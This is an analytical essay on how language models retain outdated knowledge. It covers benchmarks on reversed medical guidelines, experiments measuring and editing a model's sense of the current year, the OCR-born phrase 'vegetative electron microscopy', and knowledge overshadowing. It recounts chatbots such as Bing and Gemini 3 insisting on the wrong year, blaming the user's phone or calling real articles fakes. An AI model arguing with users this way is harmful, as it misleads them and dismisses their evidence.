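| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% |

When these models were wrong, they often chose the older recommendation. GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often as the average alternative, and Llama 3.1 8B three to four times as often. This is better evidence of outdated knowledge than the shares in MedChangeQA, although the alternatives may have been easier to rule out.

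When the question named the older guideline, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the newer guidelines. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose historical knowledge during training. A simpler possible explanation is that the year in the question did not affect the models' answers. In that case, a model would give the same answers to both versions of the test, and its historical accuracy would equal its share in the "older recommendation" column above. Across all 14 models, that share is between 17% and 51% of the share for the newer recommendation, which is close to the range Guan and colleagues found.

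GPT-5 made some use of the year. It chose the older recommendation for 37.7% of the older guidelines. In a separate run, it chose the newer recommendation for 79.7% of the newer guidelines, so it chose the older one for at most 20.3% of them. Apart from random variation between answers, the change of year therefore raised the rate at which it chose the older recommendation by at least 17 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives a rise of at least 5 points.

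Search tools raised GPT-5's historical accuracy to 52% in the best case, so it still got nearly half of those questions wrong.

### Whether the two results conflict

The first study reports that models favour old conclusions, and the second that they recall old recommendations poorly. These findings can both be true. Suppose a model has learned only the undated claim that probiotics prevent the bowel disease. It will give the old answer to an undated question. It will also answer correctly when asked what the 2014 review concluded, but only because the claim happens to match that review. If later training replaces the claim with the newer conclusion, also undated, the model will answer the undated question correctly and get the 2014 question wrong. A model whose knowledge is current but undated is therefore likely to score low on historical questions.

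The studies differ on how often models give the old conclusion. In TempoMed-Bench, models chose the newer recommendation two to six times as often as the older one, while in MedChangeQA they did about equally well on both.

The design of the tests probably explains part of the gap. TempoMed-Bench questions include the recent year and list the newer recommendation among the options, so a model only has to recognise it. The newer option can also look better for other reasons, as in a published example about radiotherapy safety checklists, where it is the longest and most thorough of the four. A model that picks the most careful-sounding option would score well on the newer guidelines and badly on the older ones without remembering either. MedChangeQA can instead overstate knowledge of the older conclusions, because its labels are so broad that a model can match an old conclusion without having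 learned it.

Like the other studies, the one by Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping at the training cutoff.

### Asking about every year from 2000 to 2026

Guan and colleagues tested more directly whether models attach dates to recommendations. They chose guidelines with exactly two versions and wrote one statement from each version. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked the model whether it agreed with each statement according to the latest guideline issued by that year. A model that dates the recommendations correctly should accept only the older statement for years before the guideline changed, and only the newer one afterward.

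The published percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so the table converts them into cases out of 55.

| Pattern of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only the newer statement in every year | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Accepts only the older statement in every year | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
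| Accepts both in every year | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| Rejects both in every year | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No consistent pattern | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

The five models switched from the older recommendation to the newer one in the right year in only 3 of 275 cases. In 59 cases they kept to one recommendation in every year, and in 44 of those it was the newer one. In the other 15, about 5% of all cases, the model accepted the older recommendation and rejected the newer one whatever the year. These are the clearest examples of a model treating an old conclusion as an undated fact, and none came from GPT-5.

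Strict scoring partly explains why so many cases are inconsistent. Each case combines 54 answers, 27 for each statement. If a model with a clear preference gave a stray answer 2% of the time, about two thirds of its cases would contain at least one.

The expected pattern is also questionable because none of the older guidelines in TempoMed-Bench, which date from 2001 to 2025, existed in 2000. A model might decline to accept the older statement for 2000 for that reason, and the scoring would count this against it. GPT-5 was the only model not run at temperature 0, so some of its inconsistency may be random.

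Even with these reservations, the two studies suggest that models mostly hold medical conclusions as undated facts. A model may store a date with a conclusion, as in Mistral's reference to the 2014 review, without using it to limit when the conclusion applies. GPT-5 responded partly to the year, which shows that dates can still have some effect.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models seem to give the corrected advice for most long-standing reversals. Ahmed and colleagues, who studied outdated documents, also asked 12 models about medical reversals without giving them a document. All 12 answered nearly every question correctly about 33 reversals that were already several years old when the models were trained. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and Qwen2.5 7B 61%. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, did better still. The recent questions may be harder, but lower scores on them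 are also what one would expect if corrections take time to become as common as the old advice in the training text.

Results are less reassuring for lung cancer, whose guidelines change several times a year. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared the lung cancer questions in an older test, MedGUIDE, with current US guidelines. Only 43.8% of the answers in the test's key were still valid. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% against that key, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%.

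Even if both models answered every still-valid question correctly, they must have given the outdated answer to at least 68% and 73% of the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 50.6%, the minimum is 12%. Claude also scored lower than the other two on liver cancer questions, where 92% of the key was still valid, so its low lung cancer score may not reflect newer knowledge.

A model that scores high against an outdated answer key might not give the old advice unprompted. The test is based on earlier guidelines, so its options may not include the current recommendation, and a model that knows that recommendation might choose the closest option. Huang and colleagues present these scores as background, not as a controlled comparison.

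When the prompt contains the new evidence, most of the remaining errors are omissions. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation, its year, and evidence from the updated guideline. They used 1,709 revisions from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included every important part of it in only 77.9%.

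Zeng and colleagues examined how old advice persists most closely in a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The model wrongly kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and in 4.3% when prompted to prioritize the new evidence. The rate was highest, at 10.7%, when the new guideline changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, as the 2023 review did for probiotics.

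## Models that place themselves in the wrong year

A language model needs today's date to judge whether a medical recommendation or an office-holder is still current, but it has no clock. Developers often supply the date in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from users. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 returned the exact date even when he supplied his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding the date itself. Without a supplied date, a model has to infer the year from its training text. Even with one, some models have kept responding that the date was wrong.

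### Chatbots that denied the date

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the chatbot said the film was not out yet and explained, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* reports that the chatbot gave the correct date to users who simply asked for it.

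Later models made similar mistakes. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 why it had called dates in 2025 "far in the future". The model apologised for its error but still assumed it was 2024, saying that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) recounts the best-known case, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model refused to believe it was 2025 and dismissed the articles and images he showed it as AI-generated fakes. He thought he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, and he had forgotten to turn on web search. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

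A model can get the year wrong even when its prompt gives the correct date. Alice Blair, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes a system prompt that correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 placed that date in the future and treated her newsletter about recent AI news as fiction, but the edits it sent back showed no sign of this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the US secretary of war while describing the search results in its reasoning as satire or an alternate reality. The error can also involve a date before the model's training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a post by Willison about Google's image model Nano Banana, which placed December 2024 in the future even though its documented cutoff was June 2025.

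These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to share strange conversations than ordinary ones. But in several, the model stated one date and reasoned from another, so a model's outdated sense of the present may not be a single belief.

### Two measures of the current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by measuring a model's current year in two ways. For the first, they gave the model the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probability that a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") came next with the probability of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). The associative year is the first year for which the present and future verbs together are more probable than the past ones. If a model continues "In 2022 there" with "was" and "In 2023 there" with "will", its associative year is 2023.

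The second measure, the declarative year, is the average of the years the model gives, using greedy decoding, in response to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The associative year is the estimate mentioned earlier that came much closer than perplexity to the training cutoffs of 13 base models (models that have only been pre-trained). A version of the test that named a month as well as a year was off by nine months on average, but more than half of the error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, whose tenses changed only at January 2029. Without that model, the average error was under five months.

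A simple example shows why verb tense might keep up with the cutoff when other knowledge does not. Suppose that every year, writers produce 100 sentences about each earlier year in the past tense, 100 about the current year in the present and 100 about the next year in the future. If the training text ends in December 2023, it contains 200 past-tense sentences about 2021, written in 2022 and 2023, and 200 in the other tenses. For 2022, it contains only 100 past-tense sentences but still 200 in the other tenses, so the associative year is 2022. The study found the same year for all three of its Llama models with a December 2023 cutoff. Old pages make up much of the web, but they hardly affect the result because a page from 2015 seldom mentions 2022.

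The associative year was much the same with six other sentence openings and a larger set of verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried putting the verb before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2019" and "The party is fun in 2019". The probabilities of both sentences rose towards the cutoff and dropped sharply there. This is weaker support, because both probabilities would also drop if the training text mentioned later years less often.

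### How models learn each year

OLMo 2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the model's associative year with the text it was trained on. The model was pre-trained first on general web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The researchers built two tables of counts from samples of each stage. The n-gram table counted the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The co-occurrence table counted any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then calculated an associative year from each table in the same way as for a model.

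| Source of the associative year | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| N-gram counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

All four moved later in the second stage. The models' tense probabilities for individual years were also closer to the counts than to a baseline with the same overall mix of tenses but no information about the year. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain a model on altered pre-training text, but one would expect it if the models learned their tenses from these sentences.

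The declarative year develops later, during supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example prompts with suitable responses. After both stages of pre-training, the 1B model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year an average probability of 6%. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. The 7B model's average answer went from 2016 to 2023, and the probability it gave its chosen year rose from 6% to 53%. For both models, 2023 was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

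The lack of variation is partly due to greedy decoding. With 2023 at a probability of 60%, sampling at temperature 1 would produce something else about four times in ten. The fine-tuned model's stated year therefore stays the same when the question is rephrased, but it would often change under resampling, which is a weaker test.

To find out what fine-tuning contributes, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it on the 1B model after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still gave the same year for every prompt that produced one, but that year was 2021 and its average probability was only 19%. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, while the years in the examples determined which year the model gave and raised its probability. When the researchers instead added 200 to every number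 from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data, the model gave the year as 2223.

The two measures also seem to depend on different computations inside the model. For verb tense, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo 2 7B's activations at the last token of the year. When they replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the verb tense usually changed to match that other year. The direction worked across a wide range of layers. Replacing the value along a random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs in which the tense was not supposed to change.

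To study the stated year, Van Adrichem and colleagues switched off parts of the network at one token at a time, using four wordings such as "What is the date today?" and "Current year:". The parts that mattered differed from one wording to another, and they conclude that the stated year has no consistent mechanism. However, they searched for a shared direction only in the tense task, and switching off parts of the network might miss such a direction in the stated-year task.

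### Attempts to change the year

If both measures reflected one belief, changing one should change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three kinds of change on versions of OLMo 2 1B: a system prompt that said "The current year is" followed by the target year, fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and direct edits to selected parameters, using ROME for the declarative year and MEMIT for the associative year. Each table cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

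| Target | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
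| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Giving the year in the system prompt worked much better on the year a model stated than on its associative year, the one its tenses implied. The test used all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A model whose fine-tuning had included such a prompt stated exactly the right year 94.6% of the time, but its associative year matched the target only 1.7% of the time, or for about six targets, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. For a model without that extra training, the stated year was right 50.7% of the time and the associative year 1.4% of the time. Few of these targets resemble the update a developer needs, which is a year or two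 forward.

Year-shifted fine-tuning moved the stated year to within a year of each of the eight targets, but the associative year matched only one target, 2029. For the four targets in the past, the associative year was always 2020. It came within one year of the 2041 target and eight years of the 2058 target, which looks like partial success.

A second measure makes that success doubtful. For each year from 1900 to 2250, van Adrichem and colleagues calculated a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct tense for the target date. A model that gave each tense a probability of one half would average 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The models with targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058 did worse, averaging 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52. Before the associative year, the past tense is at least as probable as the alternatives, which keeps the penalty there at 0.69 or less.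 The high averages must therefore come mostly from later years, where these models often went back to the past tense. Fine-tuning had changed the year at which the models first switched tense, but it had not given them a consistent new present.

The edit aimed at the associative year did much better. It brought the associative year within six years of every target, with penalties of 0.10 or less, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The edit aimed at the declarative year reached all eight targets but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023.

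This result is less surprising because the two edits changed different things. The declarative edit changed only how the model completes "The current year is". The associative edit trained the model to use the right tense for many separate years, in sentences like "In 1995 he". It taught the model what would follow from a new date without changing any central record of the date, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a record exists.

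Results were more mixed for larger and newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 series the same kind of system prompt. The table shows how often each measure exactly matched the target.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
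| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Qwen3.5 27B's tenses matched the prompted year exactly for about 187 of the 351 targets, so Van Adrichem and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this as a failure to shift the associative year in every family. A prompt can change the year implied by some models' tenses, though not reliably, and size alone doesn't predict which models it will work on. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the tenses followed the prompt slightly or considerably more often than the stated year did, so either measure can follow the prompt more often than the other.

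### Why Gemini doubts the date

Verb tenses come from pre-training, but the refusals to accept the date seem to come largely from fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied these refusals under the name "date confusion". The researchers gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and used another model to count how often a response or its reasoning expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

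Researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, changing only the responses. When the responses came from a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model still doubted the date. The doubt largely disappeared when the responses were the ones Olmo 3 was originally trained on, and responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, had a similar effect. Every run started from the same pre-trained model, so what Gemini 3 Flash learned about the year in pre-training can't be enough by itself to cause the denials.

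Most of the effect came from 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, for which the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when the researchers used Gemini's responses throughout and deleted the 734 prompts, date confusion hardly changed. They suggest that doubting the date fits the rest of Gemini's behaviour well enough for the model to pick it up from other examples. To correct the error, a developer apparently has to replace the bad responses about dates with better ones rather than just delete them.

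The problem may not be limited to Google's models. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test and found that two of Google's open Gemma models showed signs of doubting the date, but not much more than Qwen3.5 27B did. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5 27B stated the year given in its prompt every time. A model can apparently repeat a date it has been given and still show signs of doubting it when it is given a document from that year.

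### A belief about the date or a habit of grammar

These experiments don't establish that a model told the new year still believes it is the old one, because the associative year may not measure belief. The n-gram table also has an associative year, but it is only a list of counts and doesn't believe anything about the date. Similarly, a person who writes last year's date on a form in January usually knows what year it is.

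Two of van Adrichem and colleagues' checks support this reading. In one, they took activations from sums containing a number that looks like a year, such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and put them into the tense prompts along the direction they had found. In several early layers, the tense changed as expected more than 90% of the time. In those layers, the direction seems to represent the size of a four-digit number, whether or not the number is a date. The effect weakened in later layers, so the model eventually distinguishes years from other numbers.

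The other check used an event instead of a year, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. A model that worked out the event's date and compared it with the present should use the future tense here. Instead, the past tense dominated for all the events, including future ones, before and after fine-tuning. This may be partly because people usually write "During the Olympics, there" about past Olympics, but that is also a habit of wording, and the models followed it even when it conflicted with the date.

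Other ways of estimating a model's present give different years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years were, from 1525 to 2524. People tend to perceive finer differences close to a reference point, so the researchers looked for the period in which the models rated neighbouring years least alike. Five models had a fairly clear reference year: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. They warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates.

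Fine-tuning can also separately change the year whose facts a model presents as current. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers from 2010, as they had with answers from 2022, again without mentioning a date in the prompts. Its score on new questions, graded against the 2010 answers, rose to as much as 2.8 times that of the original model. So fine-tuning can move a model's answers back more than a decade, whereas year-shifted fine-tuning never moved OLMo 2's tenses earlier than 2020. The models and methods differ, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure verb tense or ask their model what year it was.

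Of the stability tests described earlier, asking about the consequences of a date would help most here. If a system prompt changes the stated year to 2029, a model that has adopted the new date should say that someone born in January 2000 is 29 and treat a 2028 election as over. Van Adrichem and colleagues came close to such a test when they asked, in two of their ten questions, for both the year and the weekday of Valentine's Day or New Year's Day, but their measure used only the year.

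## A scanning error that became a scientific term

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. It resembles "scanning electron microscopy" (SEM), a real technique in which a narrow beam of electrons scans a sample to image its surface. "Vegetative" is also a real term, which bacteriologists use for growing cells as opposed to dormant spores. Unlike outdated medical advice or the names of former office-holders, the phrase was never correct. It is also rare, so it shows what a language model can learn from very few documents.

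### Two separate mistakes

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Decades later, optical character recognition (OCR) software converted scans of the pages into text and read straight across the gap between two columns. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces one of the pages, from 1959, where "vegetative", in a sentence about bacterial cell walls, is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column.

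The phrase then appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*rubeshi*) and "vegetative" (*ruyeshi*) differ by one dot, and the letters that differ are next to each other on a Persian keyboard. By 15 April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

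Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, had suggested instead that an AI model learned the phrase from the 1959 scan and produced text that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised. This can't easily explain the first two papers, because GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce the phrase, came out in 2020.

Other evidence also points to a mistranslation. A reader commenting on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Hat, pointed out that many of the papers print the abbreviation SEM beside the phrase, as in "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". An author who had picked up the phrase from a bacteriology scan would have no reason to put an S in the abbreviation, but a translator who misread "scanning" could easily have left it in place. Another reader thought the two mistakes might have reinforced each other, because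 a translator who doubted the phrase could have searched for it online, found the 1959 paper and taken that as confirmation. The paper does come up in such a search, but there is no evidence that any translator relied on it.

### A retraction, two corrections and a defence

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. That November, he commented on it under a pseudonym on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, partly because of the odd wording. The publisher had found a group of articles with other problems, including compromised peer review and irrelevant references. Another publisher, MDPI, kept a paper that contained the phrase and corrected the wording to "scanning electron microscopy".

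Elsevier at first defended the wording, which appeared in a 2024 review of uses for agricultural waste. The review used the phrase in summarising an earlier study of cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. According to a reader of Language Hat, that study had used scanning electron microscopy. But an Elsevier spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that bacterial cellulose is hardly a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

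### How the models completed the old papers

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still made the error. The article doesn't give the number of snippets or attempts, so it is unclear how consistent the models were.

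A screenshot shows the result for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the blogger also tested on the height of Mount Bartle Frere. The 17 most probable completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy", and Snoswell and colleagues describe them as 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction. This ratio presumably compares individual completions. Each of the 17 is at least as probable as the eighteenth, so together they must be at least 17 times as probable. The ratio therefore shows that the phrase was much more probable than any single alternative after that snippet, but not how probable it was overall.

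Snoswell and colleagues reasoned that a model that completes the snippet this way has probably seen the phrase in training. They compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could name it only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources. Many other developers also use Common Crawl, which could explain why Claude produced the phrase.

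The argument is plausible but indirect. Snoswell and colleagues don't report finding the merged text in a crawl, and GPT-3's training data also included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI never published. The older models may also have failed because they were smaller. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and larger models are better at memorising text they have seen only a few times. The comparison therefore can't show that the phrase was missing from the older models' training data.

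The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are even harder to trace to the scans, because some of the later papers were also online by the time developers trained these models. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems, but its survival from 2020 to 2024 is not strong evidence of that, especially if each new model learned it from the same web pages.

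### A memorised string or an accepted claim

The completion test measures only whether a model has memorised a string, meaning that it can reproduce the words when given the text that came before them. It doesn't measure whether the model has accepted a claim, meaning that it treats the claim as true in other settings, for example by recommending vegetative electron microscopy to someone who needs to examine a sample. Once the software had merged the columns, the digital copy of the paper contained the phrase, so a model that predicted it was predicting the document correctly. A model can do this without treating the technique as real.

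The phrase's rarity also makes models less likely to accept it widely. Suppose the training text contains "vegetative electron microscopy" 30 times and "scanning electron microscopy" 300,000 times. A model that matched those shares would write "vegetative" about once in 10,000 times when naming one of the two. The snippets make the phrase more likely to appear because they reproduce the unusual context in which it occurred. A Language Hat reader similarly argued that language models tend to repeat common phrases rather than one-offs. The test therefore doesn't fully support the headline of the Freethink article, which states that AI "thinks" the technique is real.

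Developers also trained the models differently after pre-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that later training reduces some of the errors that models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions. This training is less likely to have directly corrected a phrase as obscure as this one, since few people who rate answers would have come across it. But it may have made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 more likely to question an unfamiliar term when a user asks about it, even if they still complete the old passage with the phrase.

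The simplest way to tell whether a model has accepted the term as real or only memorised it is to ask, without showing it the passage, whether vegetative electron microscopy exists and how it works. A model may invent an explanation for any technical-sounding name, so the tester should also ask about made-up techniques that never appeared in the training text, such as "dormant electron microscopy", and about real but uncommon ones. If the model describes the vegetative and dormant kinds equally readily, it is just accepting the premise of the question. If it rejects the dormant kind but repeatedly describes the vegetative one, it has probably learned that the phrase names something real.

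To test the belief further, the tester could ask about its consequences, such as what equipment a laboratory needs for the technique or whether it can show the inside of a cell, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other across samples. A model that has only memorised the words should give a different account each time, unless it silently reads "vegetative" as "scanning". To check for that, the tester could ask how the technique differs from scanning electron microscopy. The tester could also ask the model to proofread a new paper's methods section that contains the phrase. A model that recognises the mistake should change "vegetative" to "scanning", and one that accepts the technique should leave the phrase alone. The editor-in-chief at Elsevier also left the phrase in, and he supplied a meaning for it.

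No published study appears to have tested models released in 2026 on these questions. The results would now be hard to interpret, because newer models have probably been trained on articles about the error. A 2026 model may reject the technique because those articles describe the phrase as a famous mistake, which wouldn't show how GPT-3 treated it before anyone had explained it. If the same model also completed the 1959 passage with the phrase, that would still show that it had memorised the string while rejecting the claim. To study acceptance without the influence of the corrections, researchers would need a similar error that nobody has written about yet.

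### Why the phrase is hard to filter out

A developer could delete every document that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", but this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, including Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* and, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, their own. An exact search could also miss copies in which the phrase is split by a line break or ends in "microscope". Deduplication would not solve the problem either, because the papers that use the phrase are mostly different documents.

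Keyword searches find only errors that someone has already noticed. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for suspicious wording, now searches for this phrase because people had already spotted it. Other errors from merged columns probably remain undiscovered. A commenter on Language Hat attributes the words "shake my booty" in an 1863 English edition of *Don Quixote* to the same kind of mistake.

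General checks for scanning errors usually look for damaged words. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a program, used on a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, that flags words with a stray symbol inside them, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lower-case letter, or at least four letters and no vowel. It flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned texts and 0.26% in clean transcriptions, so the estimated true error rate in the scans is about 1.57%. That estimate excludes column merges unless they also damage a word. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would pass all four checks because each word is spelled correctly.

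Finding this kind of error requires a program that considers how words fit together. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a 400-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled scanning errors. It estimates whether each token is likely to be an error. In principle, such a model could learn to detect when a sentence changes subject halfway through a line, but merged columns may be rare among its training examples. Running it on every token is also slow for a collection as large as Common Crawl, which contains millions of gigabytes.

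Rescanning the two old papers with software that recognises columns would remove the original error, but it wouldn't change the later papers or the copies in existing datasets. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't check whether the company has removed the phrase.

### From model output back to training text

Papers written with the help of language models could put the phrase back on the web. A model learns it from a scan and writes it into a draft, the author publishes the paper without noticing, and a crawler collects the paper for the next model's training data. Snoswell and colleagues began their tests because the phrase had become more common in papers in the 2020s, and they warn that such errors could perpetuate themselves. François Chollet, an AI researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Freethink that the effect is real and will cause more problems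 as datasets include more model-generated text.

For this phrase, the loop is still a hypothesis. The tests show that models produce the phrase after text from the old papers, but few authors would give a model that text while writing about wastewater. Nobody has shown that a model wrote the phrase into any of the 22 papers. The retracted paper was published before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, although its authors could have used an earlier tool. Mistranslation and plagiarism could account for much of the increase. If models were involved, they more likely translated or paraphrased drafts that already contained the phrase and left it in.

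Such a loop can make a common error more common and a rare one rarer. Suppose developers train each new model only on the previous model's output, sampled at temperature 0.5, and each model reproduces the shares in its training text. Each round then squares the odds of an error. An error with a 1% share has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 9,801 after one round. An error with a 75% share has odds of 3 to 1, which become 81 to 1 after two rounds, raising its share to nearly 99%. Real training data also contains text written by people, which would slow both changes.

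By this reasoning, the loop would make the phrase rarer in general writing about microscopes, where "scanning" is far more probable. It could still make the phrase more common in narrow contexts where "vegetative" is already the more probable word, such as paraphrases of papers that contain the phrase.

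## Facts about one person or thing given to another

A model can attribute a fact about one person to another even if every sentence in its training text is true. The two facts only need to share some wording, and one needs to be much more common than the other. These errors therefore differ from "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from a scanning mistake, and from errors that models learn from text that consistently swaps one name for another.

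TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, includes questions that can prompt this kind of mistake. One describes a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who had an international upbringing and founded several companies, and ends with "He's called 'Elon' what?" The reference answer is Ganor, but Meta's Llama 2 Chat answered "Elon Musk", according to *Truth Forest* (2023). *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifted a model's activations in directions associated with true statements while it answered, and the answer changed from "Elon Musk" to a longer description of Musk.

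Someone who had never heard of Elon Ganor would probably guess Musk too, since he fits the first name and most of the description. So the answer doesn't show whether the model had learned about Ganor and failed to use that knowledge, or had learned nothing about him. More text about Ganor would help in the second case but might not in the first.

### How a common fact displaces a rarer one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use "overshadowing" to mean that a more frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording. In their opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" is so strongly associated with him that the word "singer" has too little effect.

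One definition of overshadowing compares two groups of training statements. In the larger group, some shared words plus a distinguishing phrase *a* lead to answer A. In the smaller group, the same shared words plus a different phrase *b* lead to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains *b* and the model still answers A.

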